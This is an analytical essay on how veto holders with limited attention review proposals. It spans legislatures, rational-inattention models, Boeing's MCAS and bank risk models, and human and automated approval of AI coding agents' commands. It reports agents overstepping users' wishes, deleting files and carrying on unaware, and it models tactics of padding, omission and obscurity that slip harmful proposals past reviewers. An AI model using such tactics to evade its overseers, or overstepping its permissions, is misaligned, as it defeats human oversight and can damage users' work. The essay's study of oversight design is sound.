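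Of the 22 disapprovals in 2025, 18 concerned the environment, a further sign that Congress mostly refuses rules because it wants something else. The House of Commons has rejected no instrument since 1979. It has even less reason to refuse, because the ministers who write the instruments normally lead the majority that votes on them.

### Experts on the legislature's own staff

Congress has also hired experts of its own. It created GAO in 1921 to audit agencies' books, and members can also ask GAO to investigate how well policies work. In 1974 it added the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates what bills would cost, so that members did not have to depend on the president's figures. In Niskanen's example, such an office could tell the legislature that each thousand inspections costs $12 million. A legislature that can amend the budget would then choose 4,000 inspections. One that can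 only accept or reject it would still face an offer of 8,000, but would know how little it gained by accepting.

The Office of Technology Assessment, which Congress set up in 1972, wrote long reports on technical subjects. In 1995 a new Republican majority ended its funding, which saved a little over $20 million a year, and cut House committee staff by about a third. The Government Accountability Office has since taken on some technology assessment. Nobody can say with much confidence which decisions would have gone differently if the Office of Technology Assessment had survived.

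Broader evidence suggests that staff matter. Alexander Bolton and Sharece Thrower (2016) found that presidents who faced a Congress of the other party issued fewer executive orders when Congress had more staff and money, but not when it had little. Those better-resourced Congresses may also have differed in other ways. Huber and Shipan similarly found that distrustful legislatures write detailed laws only if they have the capacity.

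An expert office can help legislators only with the questions it is allowed to answer. GAO reports within 15 days on every major rule, including any with an annual effect of $100 million or more. But GAO's *FAQs on the Congressional Review Act* explains that the office checks whether the agency followed the required steps and does not comment on the quality of the rule. A member who reads the report learns whether the agency did a required cost-benefit analysis, but has to find out elsewhere whether the analysis is good.

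### What to require beforehand

A veto holder can set useful conditions without understanding any particular proposal. She can require early notice, which gives people who might object time to study the proposal. Notice works best when she sends it to people likely to disagree with the proposer. If the proposer must publish his reasons and evidence, his rivals can check them, and he has something to lose if they are false.

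A veto holder can also require the proposer to present alternatives. American agencies planning a major project with environmental effects have to describe other options, including doing nothing. This makes pandering easier to spot, but the agency chooses which alternatives to describe and can pick weak ones. Picking only weak ones is harder if the veto holder asks an opponent of the project to suggest one of the alternatives.

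Regular reports are more useful if the veto holder fixes their contents and dates before anything goes wrong. When the Israeli chief executive stopped reporting indicators that had deteriorated, his board would have noticed if it had been expecting the same figures every quarter. When figures are due on a schedule, their absence is itself a sign of bad news.

She should also decide what happens if she does nothing. Under the Congressional Review Act, a rule stands unless Congress acts. Lupia and McCubbins note that a legislature can reject a proposal by doing nothing if the proposal needs its explicit approval. If Congress had to approve ten rules a day, it would either block most of them or approve them in bulk, so requiring explicit approval makes more sense for a few important decisions.

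A power with an expiry date lapses unless the legislature renews it. A legislature that cannot judge a new power today can grant it for five years, after which the agency has to return with evidence of what it did. The legislature can then judge results instead of forecasts. But people may have come to rely on the programme by then, and ending it may do more damage than never starting it would have. An agency that expects this has an incentive to make itself hard to do without before the five years are up.

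## Choosing which proposals to examine when there are too many

A veto holder who approves a proposal without reading it may be choosing sensibly. Congress could not study ten agency rules a day, and a programmer whose AI agent asks for permission every minute cannot think hard about each request. Economists use the term rational inattention for deciding how closely to look when looking takes time and effort. The right amount of attention depends on how bad a mistake would be and how good the proposals usually are.

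### The price of looking

Christopher Sims developed this approach in papers of 1998 and 2003. He measured attention by how much uncertainty it removes, and uncertainty by entropy. For a question whose answer is yes with probability *p*, entropy is −*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*). It is 0.69 when both answers are equally likely and 0.13 when one of them has a 3% chance. Each unit of information reduces the veto holder's payoff by λ, which reflects everything that makes looking difficult, such as a lack of time or training.

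Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, applied this to choices between a few options. Their decision-maker can investigate the options in any way and as thoroughly as she likes. She usually stops before she is certain, so she sometimes makes mistakes. As λ rises, her choices depend less on what the options are worth and more on what she already believed.

For a veto holder, let *v* be the value of approving a proposal rather than refusing it, and let *q* be the share of all proposals that she approves. She approves a proposal worth *v* with probability

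*q* exp(*v*/λ) / (1 − *q* + *q* exp(*v*/λ)).

She still has to choose *q*. According to *Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model* (2026), the best *q* maximises the average, over all proposals, of log(1 − *q* + *q* exp(*v*/λ)). At *q* = 1, the slope of this average is 1 minus the average of exp(−*v*/λ). If the slope there is zero or positive, no lower *q* does better. Approving everything unread is therefore optimal when

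average of exp(−*v*/λ) ≤ 1.

When λ is very large, this condition reduces to the earlier rule that she should approve everything if the average proposal is worth having. When λ is close to zero, even a rare harmful proposal makes the average in the condition very large, so she always looks.

In the running example, 97 proposals in 100 are worth +1 and 3 are worth −10. At λ = 6 the average is 0.97 × 0.846 + 0.03 × 5.294, or 0.98, so she approves everything without looking. At λ = 5 it is 1.02, and some looking pays. The formulas also give what she would catch:

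| λ | Harmful proposals refused | Good proposals refused | Points before the cost of looking | Points after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0% | 0% | 67 | 67 |
| 5 | 9% | 1% | 68.7 | 67.1 |
| 3 | 68% | 5% | 82.4 | 70.7 |
| 1 | 99.9% | 2% | 95.2 | 84.9 |

Examining proposals becomes worthwhile when λ falls just below 5.4. Finding every harmful proposal with certainty would take 13.5λ points' worth of effort per hundred proposals, so at λ = 5 it would take 67 points to gain 30. A quick check for a few warning signs is still barely worthwhile at that level.

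At λ = 6, the veto holder never refuses a proposal. *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (2017) uses "consideration set" for the options a decision-maker chooses at least some of the time, so refusal is outside hers, although she could refuse at any moment. Her approvals are rubber stamps by the strict definition, and she loses nothing by approving everything unless she can make proposals easier to examine.

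### A good record earns less scrutiny

If 5 proposals in 100 are harmful instead of 3, the average at λ = 6 rises to 1.07 and looking is worthwhile again. She then refuses 38% of the harmful proposals and 9% of the good ones. Looking becomes worthwhile at about 3.45 harmful proposals in 100.

A proposer who cuts his harmful proposals from 5 to 3 therefore hardly changes how many get through. The veto holder approves about 3.1 of the 5 when she examines proposals, but once there are only 3 she no longer examines them and approves them all. The improvement mainly saves her effort and stops her from refusing good proposals by mistake.

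If she has stopped examining proposals and his record later slips back to 5 harmful ones in 100, she will find out only when the harm appears. The model assumes that her estimate of the harmful share is correct, but a veto holder who never examines proposals has no good way to update it.

How harm is spread across proposals also matters. Three proposals worth −10 each do the same total damage as one worth −30, but at λ = 6 the average is 0.98 with the three smaller harms and 2.32 with the single large one, so looking is clearly worthwhile in the second case. This is partly because searching for something rare takes little effort when effort is measured by entropy. People may instead find rare things harder to search for, since it is hard to stay alert for something that almost never happens.

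### Persuading someone who is short of attention

A proposer can influence how closely the veto holder looks by leaving things out. Even a proposer who shares her goals exactly may have reason to do this, so a short proposal isn't necessarily suspicious. In *Optimal Attention Management* (2020), a teacher wants a student to learn as much as possible, but the student dislikes the effort of concentrating. When concentrating takes a moderate amount of effort, the teacher does best to withhold some material, because the student then studies the more relevant part more carefully and makes better decisions.

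A biased proposer can use the same tool to his own advantage. *Persuading an inattentive and privately informed receiver* (2024) discusses a model by Bloedel and Segal in which attention costs λ per unit of entropy. The sender's best scheme there is "upper censorship", in which he reports exactly how poor the weaker proposals are and gives everything above a cut-off the same favourable mark. The mark saves the veto holder effort but prevents her from telling an excellent proposal from one that barely qualified. Rival proposers can help, since *Competing to Persuade a Rationally Inattentive Agent* (2019) finds that competition encourages senders to disclose more to a receiver with attention costs.

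A proposer can also get harmful proposals past the veto holder by adding good ones. Suppose 5 of his 100 proposals are harmful. At λ = 6, she looks and would catch about two of them. If he adds 50 good proposals that she cannot distinguish from the rest, the harmful share falls to 3.3%, so she stops looking and all five get through.

In this model, padding stops her from looking further only if it is worth something to her. Fifty proposals worth zero would leave the average above 1, and she would keep looking. A person with fixed working hours is easier to flood, because even worthless filler uses up her time. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a report on managing AI agents that accompanies the Singapore Consensus on AI safety research, cite Google DeepMind researchers who expect attackers to deliberately wear reviewers down and to show them harmless-looking summaries.

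### What people catch when software asks for approval

In August 2026 Anthropic published a test of how well people review requests from Claude Code, its programming agent. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran.

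Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. Anthropic's automatic checker, an AI system that reviews each command before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The checker's block rate did not change with session length.

The checker blocked 937 commands, including 800 that testers approved. Testers refused only 6 commands that the checker allowed, so requiring both to approve each command would have raised the number blocked to 943.

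The decline within a session is consistent with attention taking more effort as people get tired, which the basic model leaves out because its λ is fixed. Reviewers may also be learning rationally, since fifty harmless prompts in a row are evidence that the next one will be harmless too. Rest would help a tired reviewer, but it would not make a reviewer look if she has concluded that there is nothing to find.

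Users also act as though the prompts were not worth reading. As of June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written rules that approve some commands automatically, and many of these rules allowed nearly anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

In the running example, a reviewer with the testers' catch rate gets 67 + 30 × 0.136, or about 71 points, and the checker gets about 94. These totals subtract nothing for good commands that either would wrongly block, and Anthropic did not report how many harmless prompts the testers refused. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of the checker wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions by employees' agents. That rate would lower the checker's total by about 0.4 points. The checker would have to block 23% of good commands to lose its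 lead over the testers.

The share of commands that are dangerous in real work is presumably far below 3 in 100. With a 0.4% rate of wrong blocks, an 89% catch rate and a loss from each dangerous command equal to the value of ten routine ones, approving everything is better than using the checker when fewer than about 1 command in 2,200 is dangerous. This comparison understates the checker's value, because a wrongly blocked agent can usually try another way, and deleting a database can do far more damage than ten routine commands are worth.

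Anthropic sells Claude Code and gains when agents can work longer without interruption, so it has an interest in the result. It also chose which commands counted as clearly dangerous. The testers worked in an environment made for the study, on projects that were not their own, so they may have cared less about damage and read less carefully than programmers who could lose their own work.

Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic checker. Users chose which mode to use, so projects may have differed between the two modes, and an AI model graded the harm.

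The checker also makes mistakes. The earlier version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. The company advises users to keep reviewing high-stakes changes themselves.

### When code arrives faster than reviewers can read it

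Programmers usually submit a change as a pull request, which a colleague reviews before it becomes part of the shared code. The reviewer can ask for changes, so she has more than a veto, but she faces the same shortage of time. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests merged per engineer.

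The company reached the target after ten months. Total volume grew to 3.1 times its level in early 2025, but the number of people reviewing grew only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI system rose from about 19% to about 84%.

As reviewers had more to read, the median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but the number she approved without comment roughly doubled. One would expect this if reviewers had a fixed amount of attention and approved the pull requests they couldn't get to.

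This did not obviously harm the company. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change, a common sign of bad code, fell slightly. He and colleagues read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they note that such measures miss security flaws, outages and code that becomes hard to maintain. Reviewers may previously have looked harder than the risk justified, or the harm may not have appeared yet, and the data are consistent with both explanations.

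Open-source projects show a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public repositories of AI research code. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no sign of AI use, and typically about 8 percentage points fewer of those with such signs. The gap disappeared when every contributor counted equally, which suggests it came from a few prolific contributors. Among the contributors who submitted the most, whom the paper calls fleet operators, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Submission volume seems to explain more of the missing review than AI authorship does.

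The pull requests that people do review may take longer. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds on code written by AI. AI review does not clearly solve the problem. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found no support for the idea that it removes the difficulty of keeping up, and its interviews suggest that reviewers turn to AI because they are overloaded.

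### How developers say they decide

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use AI agents about how often they approved seven kinds of action, such as running destructive commands or reading secret files, without close review. For at least one kind, 64% often did so. The rate was 61% among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote and 67% among everyone else, a difference that was not statistically significant.

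Knowing about the risks was not associated with more careful review. Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% said they often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers on safety-critical systems also reported more approvals without close review for six of the seven kinds of action. Perhaps people who give agents more to do learn about more problems and also get more approval prompts. We cannot tell from the survey whether this is the reason, and its respondents were volunteers describing their own behaviour.

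Developers who inspected the exact lines an agent had changed, which gave them something concrete to judge, were less likely to approve several kinds of risky action without scrutiny, including destructive commands.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Among the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. But about 77% looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% at requests they had not expected.

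Some interviewees paid less attention when the agent worked in an isolated environment, where mistakes could do little damage. That policy is sensible, and it is another reason to expect that Anthropic's testers were less careful than people working on their own machines. Salerno and colleagues also warn against treating repeated approvals as a preference. If software treats a tired person's clicks that way, it will permanently allow commands that she approved only because she was tired.

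### Ways to spend limited attention

Suppose the veto holder can read only ten of her 100 proposals but catches every harmful one she reads. If she picks the ten at random, on average she catches 0.3 harmful proposals and gets 70 points instead of 67. If she can first sort proposals by what could go wrong, and the ten riskiest include two of the three harmful ones, she gets 87.

Sorting the proposals by risk helps even if she reads none of them. The ten riskiest are eight good ones and two harmful ones, so approving all ten would lose her 12 points. If she refuses those ten unread and approves the other 90, she gets 79 points. The people behind the eight good proposals will be annoyed, but they can resubmit them with better evidence.

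The veto holder should sort the proposals herself, because a proposer who labels his own has an incentive to call a harmful one routine. She should sort by features she can observe without understanding the proposal, such as how much money it commits or whether anyone can undo it. Under Singapore's guidance on AI agents, which Bengio and colleagues summarise, organisations should require human approval for high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and anything beyond limits the user has set.

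The earlier version of Anthropic's checker sorted this way. It let agents read files and edit a project's own code without a check, since people can review and reverse those edits. It ran all other actions through a quick filter that erred on the side of blocking, then used more computation to re-examine only the actions the filter flagged. The quick filter alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of real oversteps. The second look cut wrong blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. In the running example, those rates give the two steps together about 92 points and the quick filter alone about 87. The quick filter alone would do better if more than about 7 commands in 100 were harmful.

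Random deep checks catch few harmful proposals directly, but unlike sorting, they can measure what share of the proposals that look safe are harmful. If 86 random checks turn up nothing, the veto holder can be about 95% confident that fewer than 3.45% of these proposals are harmful, which is the threshold above which examining them becomes worthwhile at λ = 6. Bengio and colleagues recommend relaxing approval requirements as agents prove reliable. A few random checks afterwards would show whether the agents have stayed reliable.

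Random checks can also deter a proposer, as the risk of exposure deters a lobbyist from lying. If the veto holder checks only 5% of proposals, the penalty needed to deter him is more than 19 times what he gains from a harmful proposal that gets through. Penalties may not deter an AI agent, but its user can still withdraw its permissions.

Another option is to group proposals into fewer, larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of single commands. This suggests that people engage more with one substantial decision than with many small ones, although users probably reject some plans only because they wanted something different. But approving a plan does not establish that each command that follows is safe. A bigger package is also harder to judge, as MPs find with statutory instruments. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 55% of developers found large changes, or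 changes across many files, difficult to review.

People sometimes prefer to make more decisions. In an experiment by Salerno and colleagues, 48 participants preferred confirming intermediate steps of a task to confirming once at the end, when an early mistake may have spoiled all the later steps. In Yan's experiment, 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Rules they wrote in advance stopped less overreach than approving each action or leaving the review to an AI model. Participants had set most of their rules to "ask", so they still had to decide on actions one at a time, and they approved most of the overreach themselves.

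A cap on the number of proposals forces the proposer to choose the ones that matter most to him. In the running example a strict cap does poorly, because ten perfectly reviewed proposals are worth at most 10 points and a hundred unread ones are worth 67. A cap makes more sense when the proposer submits filler, or when harmful proposals are common enough that the veto holder would otherwise refuse everything. In open-source projects, a cap per contributor would mostly affect the fleet operators, whose work already gets the least human review. They could respond by packing more into each pull request, so the cap would have to limit size as well as number.

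## Handling proposals that are hard to understand by design

Choosing which proposals to read helps only if the veto holder can understand the ones she chooses. A proposal may be hard to understand because its subject is complicated, as reactor physics is. The proposer may also have described a simple matter in a complicated way, for instance by spreading one fee over forty pages of contract. Or he may have left a feature out, which economists call shrouding. He has little control over how complicated the subject is, but he decides how to describe it and what to omit. She can usually tell only that the text is hard to follow, not why. If something is missing, she may not notice any difficulty at all, because the rest can read smoothly.

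### Why rivals don't always expose an omission

Gabaix and Laibson (2006), in *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets*, studied add-ons such as printer ink, whose price buyers rarely see when they buy the printer. If all buyers assumed that a hidden ink price was high, sellers would gain nothing by hiding it. Hiding it can be profitable when some buyers don't think about ink at all.

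An honest competitor may have no reason to tell customers about a hidden price. Suppose a printer costs $100 to make and its ink costs $20. A seller charges $60 for the ink and doesn't advertise the price. Half his customers pay it, and the other half buy another brand's ink for $25. He earns an average of $20 per customer on ink, and competition between sellers like him pushes the printer's price down to $80. An honest rival charges $100 for the printer and $20 for ink. He can warn an unwary customer that she is about to spend $140 instead of his $120. But once she knows about the ink price, she does best to buy the $80 printer and the other brand's ink, for $105. Gabaix and Laibson call this the "curse of debiasing" and show that it can keep prices hidden even in highly competitive markets where advertising is free.

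Opposing interest groups have a reason to check each other's claims, but a losing bidder will point out what the winner left out only if doing so would win him the contract. A board choosing between suppliers should therefore not assume that he will.

### Why good proposers also write obscurely

*The Good, the Bad and the Complex* (Asriyan, Foarta and Vanasco, 2021) models a designer who offers a product to someone who can only accept or refuse it. The designer chooses the product's quality and can make it simpler or more complex. The person deciding can see how hard the product is to understand, but not whether the difficulty comes from the subject or the designer. She reads it and forms an impression, which is more likely to be wrong if the product is complex.

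The running example, with 97 good proposals worth +1 each and 3 harmful ones worth −10, shows what follows. Suppose the veto holder misreads good and harmful proposals equally often, and does whatever is best for her given that rate:

| Chance that she misreads a proposal | Good ones approved | Harmful ones approved | Her points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0% | 97 |
| 5% | 95% | 5% | 91 |
| 10% | 90% | 10% | 84 |
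| 20% | 80% | 20% | 72 |
| Above about 24% | 100% | 100% | 67 |

In the last row, she approves everything, whatever her own impression. At a misreading rate of 30%, about 29 good proposals and 2 harmful ones would seem bad to her. Refusing them all would lose her 29 points from the good proposals and spare her a loss of only 21 from the harmful ones.

If a good proposer's clearest draft still leaves a 10% chance that the veto holder will misread it, writing clearly gives him a 90% chance of approval. Writing so obscurely that she gives up trying to understand gives him a 100% chance. Slight obscurity hurts him, because a 20% chance of misreading lowers his chance of approval to 80%. A harmful proposer gains much more from obscurity, but both have a reason to choose it, and she loses 17 points.

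This happens only if she would approve without reading. If 30 of the 100 proposals were harmful, she would refuse any proposal she couldn't follow, and a good proposer would write as plainly as he could. A harmful proposer might then write plainly too, because he could get approval only if she read his proposal and misjudged it. So neither plain writing nor complexity proves whether a proposer is acting in good faith.

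Perez-Richet and Prady (2012), in *Complicating to Persuade?*, reach the same condition with a different argument. In their model, a proposer of a bad product can always copy the complexity of a good one, and he would reveal that his product is bad if he didn't. Both therefore choose the same level, and the reviewer learns nothing about quality from it. They call this level inflated if it is higher than a good proposer would choose if there were no bad products and no reviewer. Inflation can arise only when the reviewer expects to lose more by refusing everything than by approving everything. Even then, it is certain only under further conditions, such as a limit on how well she could understand the product with her best effort. The model has many equilibria, and Perez-Richet and Prady pick the one that good proposers like best, arguing that bad proposers have to follow. They also find that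 complexity harms society if the reviewer leans towards approval while the public leans towards refusal. Credit rating agencies before the 2008 crisis may be an example.

When proposals grow more complex over time, the veto holder should ask what else has changed. Asriyan and colleagues find that complexity and quality rise together when the proposer's interests move closer to hers, because she trusts him more and reads less critically. They also find that complexity rises and quality falls when she needs a proposal more or has fewer proposers to turn to, and they connect this to research on Italian laws, which became worse and more complex when the bureaucracy worked poorly and the status quo was bad.

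### How people misjudge complex reports

These models assume a rational reader. In *Complex Disclosure*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2018) studied how real readers behave, using a laboratory game with 294 people. In each of 30 rounds, the computer gave a sender a secret number from 1 to 10. The sender could not lie about it, but chose whether the receiver saw it as a single number or as a string of up to 20 positive and negative numbers that added up to it. The receiver had 60 seconds to guess the secret number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, senders earned more for high ones, and everyone saw the result after each round.

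Senders used sums of five or fewer numbers less than half the time. Most senders with a secret number of 1 or 2 used the full 20 numbers, and most with a 9 or 10 simply showed their number. Senders with middling secret numbers used 15 or more numbers about a third of the time. If receivers had treated a long sum as a sign of a low secret number, only senders with a 1 would have had any reason to use a long sum.

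This worked, as receivers guessed 4.2 on average when the string had more than 15 numbers, while the secret number averaged 3.6. When the secret number was 1, their guesses were about 1.2 too high. Overall, they earned roughly 30% less than they would have if every sender had reported the number plainly. Repeated feedback reduced the mistakes but did not remove them, whereas in the team's earlier experiment on silence it taught receivers to be sceptical.

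Most receivers understood that senders used long strings to hide low numbers. Afterwards, receivers estimated that the numbers behind the longest strings had averaged 2.5, which was too low, and only 12.6% guessed too high. But of the 160 who also took an arithmetic test, about a third thought they had done better than they had. When Jin and colleagues simulated receivers' guesses, adding this overconfidence improved the fit far more than adding naivety about senders. Someone who adds up a long string and gets 7 should suspect an error, because few senders with a 7 would hide it, but an overconfident receiver trusts her sum.

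Most participants were students, and adding numbers for a minute is very different from reading a merger agreement over a weekend. A director can also ask questions. Still, if overconfidence is the main problem, warning her that proposers may be hiding something will not help much. She might learn more by saying what she thinks the proposal would do in two or three specific situations and having someone who knows the facts correct her before she votes.

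### What Boeing's training reviewers did not know

Boeing's 737 MAX had a flight-control system called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down without any action by the pilots. The Aircraft Evaluation Group, part of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), decided how much training pilots of older 737s needed before flying the MAX. Boeing wanted to avoid simulator training. A 2020 report by the House of Representatives' transportation committee found that Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training.

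Boeing admitted much of what happened next in a January 2021 agreement with the Justice Department. The group understood that MCAS worked only in a high-speed manoeuvre that airline pilots would hardly ever perform, but Boeing meanwhile extended the system to much lower speeds. Two Boeing technical pilots realised this in November 2016 and did not tell the group. The group's final report of July 2017 left MCAS out, so US airlines' manuals and training materials did too. MCAS pushed the nose down before both MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people. Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it to airlines. A jury later acquitted one of the two pilots of fraud.

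The reviewers had a short, clear account of the system, but it was outdated and made the system seem unimportant, so they had no reason to ask for more. Other Boeing employees had described the wider speed range to other FAA staff, who judged whether the aircraft was safe to fly. If the training group had routinely asked those colleagues what had changed in the design since its last briefing, it could have found out without the two pilots' help.

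### Banks that wrote their own risk models

Banks must fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, known as capital, which absorbs losses when borrowers default. International rules known as Basel II let a bank use its own models, once supervisors had approved them, to estimate how risky its loans were and so how much capital it needed. In Germany, according to a research brief for the Cato Institute, supervisors reviewed the models one loan portfolio at a time and delayed approval until they were comfortable that a model was reliable.

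Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022), in *The limits of model-based regulation*, used data on individual German loans to see how the approved models performed. An earlier version of the study estimates that the models understated default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage points, so a predicted rate of 1% would imply an actual rate of 1.5% to 2%. Banks reported lower risk for portfolios that had moved to the models than for those still waiting, but actual defaults and losses were higher. Banks that stood to gain more from understating risk understated it more, which honest modelling errors would not explain. Banks also charged higher interest on loans made under the new approach, which suggests that they knew the loans were riskier than the models implied.

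The models were complicated because credit risk is hard to measure, and regulators had invited banks to try. But a supervisor who checks a model's method can miss a series of small choices that all favour the bank. The problem also arose outside lending. Colliard (2015) cites work on Goldman Sachs, whose internal models implied that the losses of August 2007 included several consecutive events that should each have happened once in 10¹³⁵ years. This may have been bad modelling rather than deliberate bias, but a supervisor reading the model beforehand would have had trouble telling which.

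### Prompts that show the command but not its effect

An AI agent may produce an unreadable request without anyone intending it. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, from bug trackers, forums, social media and a database of security flaws. The reports cover 13 programs from February 2024 to March 2026. Most describe confirmed harm, but some describe attacks that researchers demonstrated or weaknesses that had not yet hurt anyone.

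Human review played a part in 105 of the reports. In 80, the user had set the agent to run without asking, and in 31, the approval prompt showed a command that did not reveal what would happen to the files. These counts overlap. Some commands were too long to follow, while others were short and looked harmless. A request to run a project's setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run. In one report, an agent tried to delete a file named "~", which is also shorthand for the user's home directory, and the command deleted that directory instead.

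The agents often knew no more than the users. In 68% of the reports that recorded the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as though nothing had gone wrong. Asking it to explain its command would not have helped in those cases. We can't tell from the 31 reports how common such prompts are, because people report disasters and not ordinary approvals. An AI agent also did much of the sorting, after the researchers had labelled 100 reports by hand.

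### Responses and what they cost

A length limit curbs padding. American companies' annual reports have no maximum length, and the average one grew from about 30,000 words in 2000 to 42,000 in 2013. A limit doesn't prevent omissions, though, and it gives the proposer an excuse for them. Boeing's account of MCAS, for example, was short enough to meet any reasonable limit. If the subject is complicated, a short version may also leave out the conditions under which the proposal fails.

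The veto holder can instead require a plain statement of effects and make clear that she approves only what it lists. The proposer then loses his authority to act if he leaves an effect out. He may respond by listing every effect he can imagine, so she also needs him to put the large and irreversible ones first. The statement has to be compulsory. In an experiment where senders could choose whether to disclose, Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann (*Spin Doctors*, 2021) found that a rule against vague messages made messages easier to interpret but led fewer types of sender to disclose anything.

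It is better still if the list doesn't come from the proposer. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes in a separate layer and shows the user which files were added, altered or deleted, so the user can keep or discard the changes. In 11 tests with hidden damage, agents that could see these effects noticed and reversed the damage in 8. In the other 3, it stayed in the separate layer, where the user could discard it. On 112 routine tasks, the agents succeeded as often as before and interrupted the user less. The system can undo changes to files but can't undo an agent reading a password, so it asks the user before the agent opens sensitive files. The method doesn't extend to proposals such as mergers, which can't be tried in a separate layer first.

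She can also refuse whatever she cannot understand. Asriyan and colleagues show that if a good proposer can always make his proposal completely clear, this policy leads to only good proposals, all of them simple, and she accepts them all. Otherwise she loses some good proposals. Suppose that in the running example the 3 harmful proposals and 20 of the good ones are too technical for her to follow. Refusing all 23 gives her 77 points, compared with 67 for approving everything. If 40 good ones are too technical, she gets only 57. The policy is better than approving everything as long as she cannot follow fewer than 30 of the good proposals, and she can follow more of them if she hires someone who understands the subject.

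Simpler rules remove the need to understand each proposal. Behn and colleagues think simpler and more transparent rules would do more for financial stability than refining banks' models further. But if a rule requires the same capital for a safe loan as for a risky one, a bank has a reason to make the risky loan, which pays more interest. In 2017, the international committee that writes the Basel rules compromised by letting banks keep using their models but not letting the result fall below 72.5% of what the standard formula gives. This limits how much a bank can gain by understating risk.

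A simple rule also has to leave room for ordinary work. Some coding agents run inside a sandbox, which blocks access to files outside a set area. Zhong and colleagues found reports of sandboxes that stopped agents from running tests or building a project, and of users who turned off the restriction because of repeated requests to lift it. One user turned off his program's deletion protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

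## Checking the proposal itself

Sometimes a veto holder can verify the proposal itself instead of judging it by its author, its evidence or how clearly it reads. Verifying a finished proposal means establishing that it is sound without having to produce it oneself. This can take a tiny fraction of the work that went into the proposal, though there are some proposals that nobody knows how to verify.

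### When checking is cheaper than finding

Factoring is the standard example of a problem whose answer is much easier to check than to find. Cook's *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) describes multiplying two 1,000-digit primes and asking someone to recover them from the product. Finding them is practically impossible, but checking a proposed answer takes a split second. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives Sudoku as an everyday case, since a solver has to try many candidates and a checker only has to look at the finished grid.

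Computer scientists call the class of such problems NP. A yes-or-no question belongs to NP if, whenever the answer is yes, some piece of evidence would let a computer confirm it quickly. Suppose a delivery firm asks whether a van can visit 50 towns in under 2,000 km. The evidence is a route, and checking it means adding up about 50 distances. Finding such a route may mean searching through an enormous number of them. Most computer scientists believe that some NP problems cannot be solved quickly, though nobody has proved it.

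A planner can easily show that his route is under 2,000 km, but there is no known short way to prove in general that no shorter route exists. This limitation matters less to a veto holder than to someone who wants the best plan, because she only has to decide whether the proposal beats the status quo.

NP contains only problems whose answers are easy to check. We therefore can't use the big gap between finding and checking answers within NP to estimate how many real proposals are easy to check.

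### A random check of a large calculation

In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds published a quick test for the product of two matrices, which are tables of numbers. Suppose a proposer claims that *C* is the product of *A* and *B*, where each table has *n* rows and *n* columns. The checker picks a list *r* of *n* numbers, each 0 or 1 at random. She multiplies *B* by *r*, then *A* by the result, and separately multiplies *C* by *r*. If the two final results differ, *C* is wrong. The three multiplications take about 3*n*² steps in total, while multiplying *A* by *B* the ordinary way takes about *n*³.

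For example, let *A* have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let *B* have rows (1, 0) and (1, 1). Their product has rows (3, 2) and (7, 4), but the proposer claims (3, 2) and (7, 5). If *r* is (1, 0), both sides of the comparison give (3, 7) and the checker misses the error. If *r* is (1, 1), they give (5, 11) and (5, 12), and the checker catches it.

Each round has at most a 50% chance of missing an error. Each wrong entry in *C* is multiplied by one number in *r*. If that number changes from 0 to 1 while the others stay fixed, the gap between the two results in that row changes by the size of the error. The gap can't be zero in both cases, so at least one of the two equally likely choices exposes the error.

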